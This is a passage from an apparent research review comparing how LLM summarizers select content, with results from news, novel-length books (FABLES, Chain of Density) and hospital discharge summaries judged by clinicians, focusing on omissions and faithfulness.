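Relevance rose by 0.63 points even though ROUGE-1 fell by 4.9 points for BART and 12.6 for Llama. Coherence fell slightly, as one would expect when the model wrote the sentences for different summaries.

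Only one student judged each pair, so agreement between the students can't be measured. The students also rated only summaries of single articles. The largest gains in automatic scores were on Multi-News, where combining sentences about several articles could harm coherence more.

In one example, a British tribunal ordered the intelligence agency GCHQ to destroy illegally intercepted messages between a Libyan dissident and his lawyers. One sentence of Llama's direct summary reported that the dissident would receive no compensation. The selected summary replaced this with the allegation that Britain was involved in his kidnapping and torture, which the human summary also mentions. But the selected summary reported the destruction order twice, in different words, despite the penalty for repetition.

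### Why the results differ

The table shows the change in each score compared with prompting the same model directly. The second faithfulness score is FactScore for Du and colleagues and AlignScore for the others.

| Method and material | Summary length | ROUGE | SummaC | Second faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls, Qwen3 8B, government reports | +44% | +4.1 | +17.8 | +1.1 |
| Two calls, Qwen3 8B, meetings | +8% | +0.4 | +0.4 | +4.7 |
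| Extract first, GPT-4.1, eight collections | about −19% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −10.5 |
| Plan first, GPT-4.1, eight collections | about +40% | −2.4 | −4.6 | −11.9 |
| Select afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B, Multi-News | not given | −6.6 | not given | +13.5 |

Du and colleagues think a separate selection step helps most with long, dense documents. Their own results fit this, but Yuan and Zhang found that, without examples in the prompt, extracting first raised ROUGE slightly more on short documents (0.7 points) than on long ones (0.3 points). Their long documents averaged between about 2,100 and 6,500 tokens, which may be too short for extracting first to help GPT-4.1 much.

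The length of the human references explains more of the disagreement about ROUGE. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Yuan and Zhang used, the human summaries average 57 tokens, while GPT-4.1's plain summaries were about 150 tokens long. Extraction shortened the summaries, bringing them closer to the reference length, and planning lengthened them. On the government reports, longer summaries scored better, so the direct prompts probably produced too little text. In both cases, a selection step could raise ROUGE by bringing the summaries closer to the reference length, even if it did not improve the choice of facts.

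The number of sentences in the list probably affects the summary's length. Du and colleagues asked for 30 sentences and got longer, more detailed summaries. Yuan and Zhang allowed at most 14 and got concise summaries with important gaps. Neither study varied the number, although it may be the most important setting in this kind of method. A user could set it for the length of text they want, just as a hospital can set the threshold of a trained selector.

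It also matters which system selects the content. In the two-call and extract-first methods, the model that writes the summary also chooses the content, so the list leaves out whatever the model overlooks. Wang and colleagues add a separate checker, MiniCheck, which can reject what the model wrote. It gives their method information that the others lack, but it mainly tests whether a statement is true. They measure importance only by word overlap with the source, which doesn't reflect that a reader would care more about a kidnapping than about compensation.

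None of these comparisons gave the prompted model an oracle list of the content in the human summary, and neither Du and colleagues nor Yuan and Zhang measured how much of the model's own list reached its summary. So when extracting first did not help, it is usually unclear whether the list was poor or the model used it poorly.

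## What human readers found missing or misplaced

Most of the scores so far come from programs, which can detect an omission only if the missing item is in a list or a reference text. A reader who knows the source can notice a missing event without either, although another reader may find something else missing.

### Readers of new novels

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) collected such judgements for whole books from 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 books for pleasure. Nearly all the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The books averaged 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600. A model summarised each book one chunk at a time, then merged neighbouring summaries in pairs until one was left.

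GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers decided whether the book supported each claim and wrote a comment on each summary about omissions, emphasis and the order of events. Checking the five summaries of each book took about 11 hours. The last three columns show the share of summaries that readers criticised for each problem.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful claims | Omissions | Overemphasis | Order of events |
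|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 19.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 34.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 61.5% |

Even the most faithful model left out something important in about half of its summaries. Among the other models, the less faithful ones did not consistently omit more. Mixtral made the most false or doubtful claims, but readers complained about its omissions no more often than about GPT-4's. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of theirs.

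Readers also found that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending and too little to the beginning, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. These two models often received a whole book at once, so Kim and colleagues suspect that they have trouble processing long inputs.

Some of the misplaced content came from acknowledgements and author biographies in the files, not from the story. This material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from every model except Claude 3 Opus. One reader complained that a summary focused on themes of the digital age, which the novel does not cover. The likely cause was a mention of the author's social media accounts on the last pages. Deleting those pages before summarising, a very simple form of explicit selection, would have prevented such errors.

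Each percentage is the share of summaries that drew a complaint, not the share of missing facts. The summaries keep about one token in 200 and so omit nearly everything, which means a reader could object to almost any of them. A second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books and agreed with the first about the faithfulness of 91% of them, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether two readers would notice the same omissions.

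### Newer models on whole books

Evidence on later models comes mainly from automatic scoring. Hicke and colleagues found that model summaries of novels emphasized endings, and that this emphasis tended to increase with model size. The order of events seems to be less of a problem. When given the full text, only two small models consistently followed chapter order less closely than Wikipedia's editors did, though this measure can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate rearrangement.

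*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports much lower faithfulness than the readers of new novels found. The share of supported summary sentences ranged from 0.151 to 0.674, with GPT-4o scoring highest. Sentences unrelated to any of a book's key facts had notably lower faithfulness scores, so models that include less of the important content may also invent more. This link could be partly circular, since a sentence about an invented event is unlikely to match a key fact.

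### More entities in the same number of words

Readers who complain about omissions might not like a summary that includes everything they missed. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested how much content a short news summary can hold. Their method, Chain of Density, uses a single prompt that has GPT-4 alternate between selecting and writing:

1. GPT-4 writes a summary of about 80 words that mentions only a few entities and fills the space with phrases such as "this article discusses".
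2. It lists one to three relevant entities from the article that the summary lacks.
3. It rewrites the summary at the same length, keeping the old entities and making room for the new ones by compressing and merging sentences.
4. It repeats the listing and rewriting until there are five summaries.

Four of the researchers read all five summaries of each of 100 news articles in random order and chose the best one for each article. In the table, density is the number of entities per token.

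| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Density | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| Second | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| Third | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| Fourth | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| Fifth | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% |
| Plain GPT-4 prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 | not included |
| Human-written | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 | not included |

Readers chose the second summary most often, and their median choice was the third. Adams and colleagues infer from this that readers prefer a density of about 0.15, which is close to that of human summaries and higher than a plain prompt produces.

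The votes support a weaker conclusion. The average choice was 3.06, close to the 3 expected if people had chosen at random. The most popular summary was also closer in density to the plain prompt's summaries than to the human ones, and readers did not compare it directly with either. The clearest result is that the share of votes fell from 30.8% for the second summary to 15.5% for the fifth, which suggests that adding entities eventually makes a summary worse.

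For an article about a cyberattack on the French television network TV5Monde, the third summary added that the network reaches 260 million homes and has a partnership with the Wallonia-Brussels Federation. To make room, GPT-4 merged the attack and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase, and readers preferred the less dense version. In a story about a football referee who did not award Newcastle a penalty, readers liked the addition of the opposing team and its goalscorers, but a metric that counts entities would score both changes as improvements.

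The four readers agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One chose the second summary for 43% of the articles, while another most often chose the fourth. No single density would have suited all four. They were researchers on the same project, so their preferences probably vary less than the general public's.

### What doctors miss in discharge summaries

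A missing fact in a discharge summary can affect a patient's treatment, so clinicians have also rated how harmful omissions could be. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians compared each text with the original physician's version without knowing which was which. Hospital doctors checked both versions against the full notes, so the original could also be marked down for omissions.

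| Measure | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Omissions accounted for about four fifths of the model's additional errors. The physicians still had no significant preference for either version and rated their overall quality about the same, probably because the model's text was shorter and read more smoothly. Asking the physicians only which summary they preferred would not have revealed the difference in content.

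Most errors were minor. The average error scored about 1.3 out of 7 for potential harm in both kinds of summary, so the model's omissions were more frequent but no more harmful on average. Eleven errors could have caused permanent harm, six by the model and five by physicians, and ten of these were omissions.

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a similar pattern in 292 cases from 16 departments of a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians, two for each case, rated summaries by GPT-4o and by physicians without knowing who had written them. The model scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness, but the median total was 14 out of 15 for both. Both reviewers would have trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine use, but only 85.3% of the model's.

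Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing such a summary should convey, and nine lacked the management plan. Length may be part of the reason. The model's summaries ranged only from 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. A model that produces about the same amount of text for every patient will probably leave out more when a case is complicated, although Mehri and colleagues did not test this.

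The Dutch reviewers did not have the patients' full records. They could notice an omission only if the other summary included the fact or the gap was obvious, so they probably missed some omissions. They also identified no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since they could not check the summaries against the full records.

Doctors who commented on a chart-summary tool also reported missing information more often than invented information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes 147 mostly positive comments from ten physicians. But one serious hallucination described a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe".

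In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's notes scored 0.16 points below physicians' notes for completeness (4.00 against 4.16 out of 5), but 0.52 points below them for "curation", or how well the content was chosen (4.24 against 4.76).

### The doctors who receive the summaries

Family doctors rely on the discharge summaries that hospital doctors write. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) asked ten primary care physicians to rate reports on 120 patients from a Spanish hospital. GPT-4.1 wrote one version of each patient's report from the hospital's template. The raters gave the model's reports an average of 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30.

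After a correction for multiple comparisons, the model's reports scored higher than the physicians' on six of 13 topics. One of the largest gains was in family history, where the physicians' reports averaged 1.28 out of 3. The model did worse on allergies, scoring 2.46 to the physicians' 2.69, and tended to use stock phrases that left unclear whether anyone had checked that the patient had no allergies. A family doctor about to prescribe a drug may care more about allergies than about all six improvements, and an average rating doesn't reflect this.

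The readers knew which reports the model had written, which may have influenced their ratings in either direction. The template may also explain why the result differs from those in San Francisco and the Netherlands. A heading for family history makes that subject hard to omit, so the template determines some of the content in advance. But the hospital's physicians had a template too, and the study did not test the model without one.

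### Systems that select first

Two other clinical studies used a more distinct selection step. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose which of up to seven types of note to read for each emergency patient, then write a one-sentence summary. It selected about half of the available notes, and its choices fitted the patient's complaint. For example, it selected electrocardiograms for every patient with chest pain and for none of those who needed a psychiatric evaluation.

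Emergency physicians preferred the model's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the original physician's in 38. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's in 56.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%), so the preference could be due to chance. They also rated the model's sentences higher for completeness, at 3.69 out of 5 compared with 3.25. However, they judged both sentences against the notes the model could choose from. The original physician had probably also talked to the patient, and the reviewers could not confirm anything learned that way.

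Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a small randomised trial in Kyoto with a system that extracts facts from the record and puts them into a template. Seventeen doctors wrote documents for six simulated eye patients, either from scratch or by editing the system's drafts. Specialists who did not know how each document had been written gave these average scores out of 10:

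| Document | Unedited draft | Doctor alone | Draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The drafts were worse than the doctors' own documents but seem to have been a good starting point. In the main analysis, the advantage of edited drafts over documents doctors wrote alone was statistically significant only for referral letters. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed. Only one specialist rated each case.

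Neither study had the same model write directly from the full record, so neither can show whether selecting first helped. The few comparisons in which people judged both versions had conflicting results. Students preferred news summaries assembled from separately selected sentences, but two other raters found GPT-4.1's summaries less complete when it extracted sentences first. The San Francisco design could settle the question for hospitals if it added a third summary of each stay, written by the same model from a selector's list, and the same doctors counted the omissions in all three.
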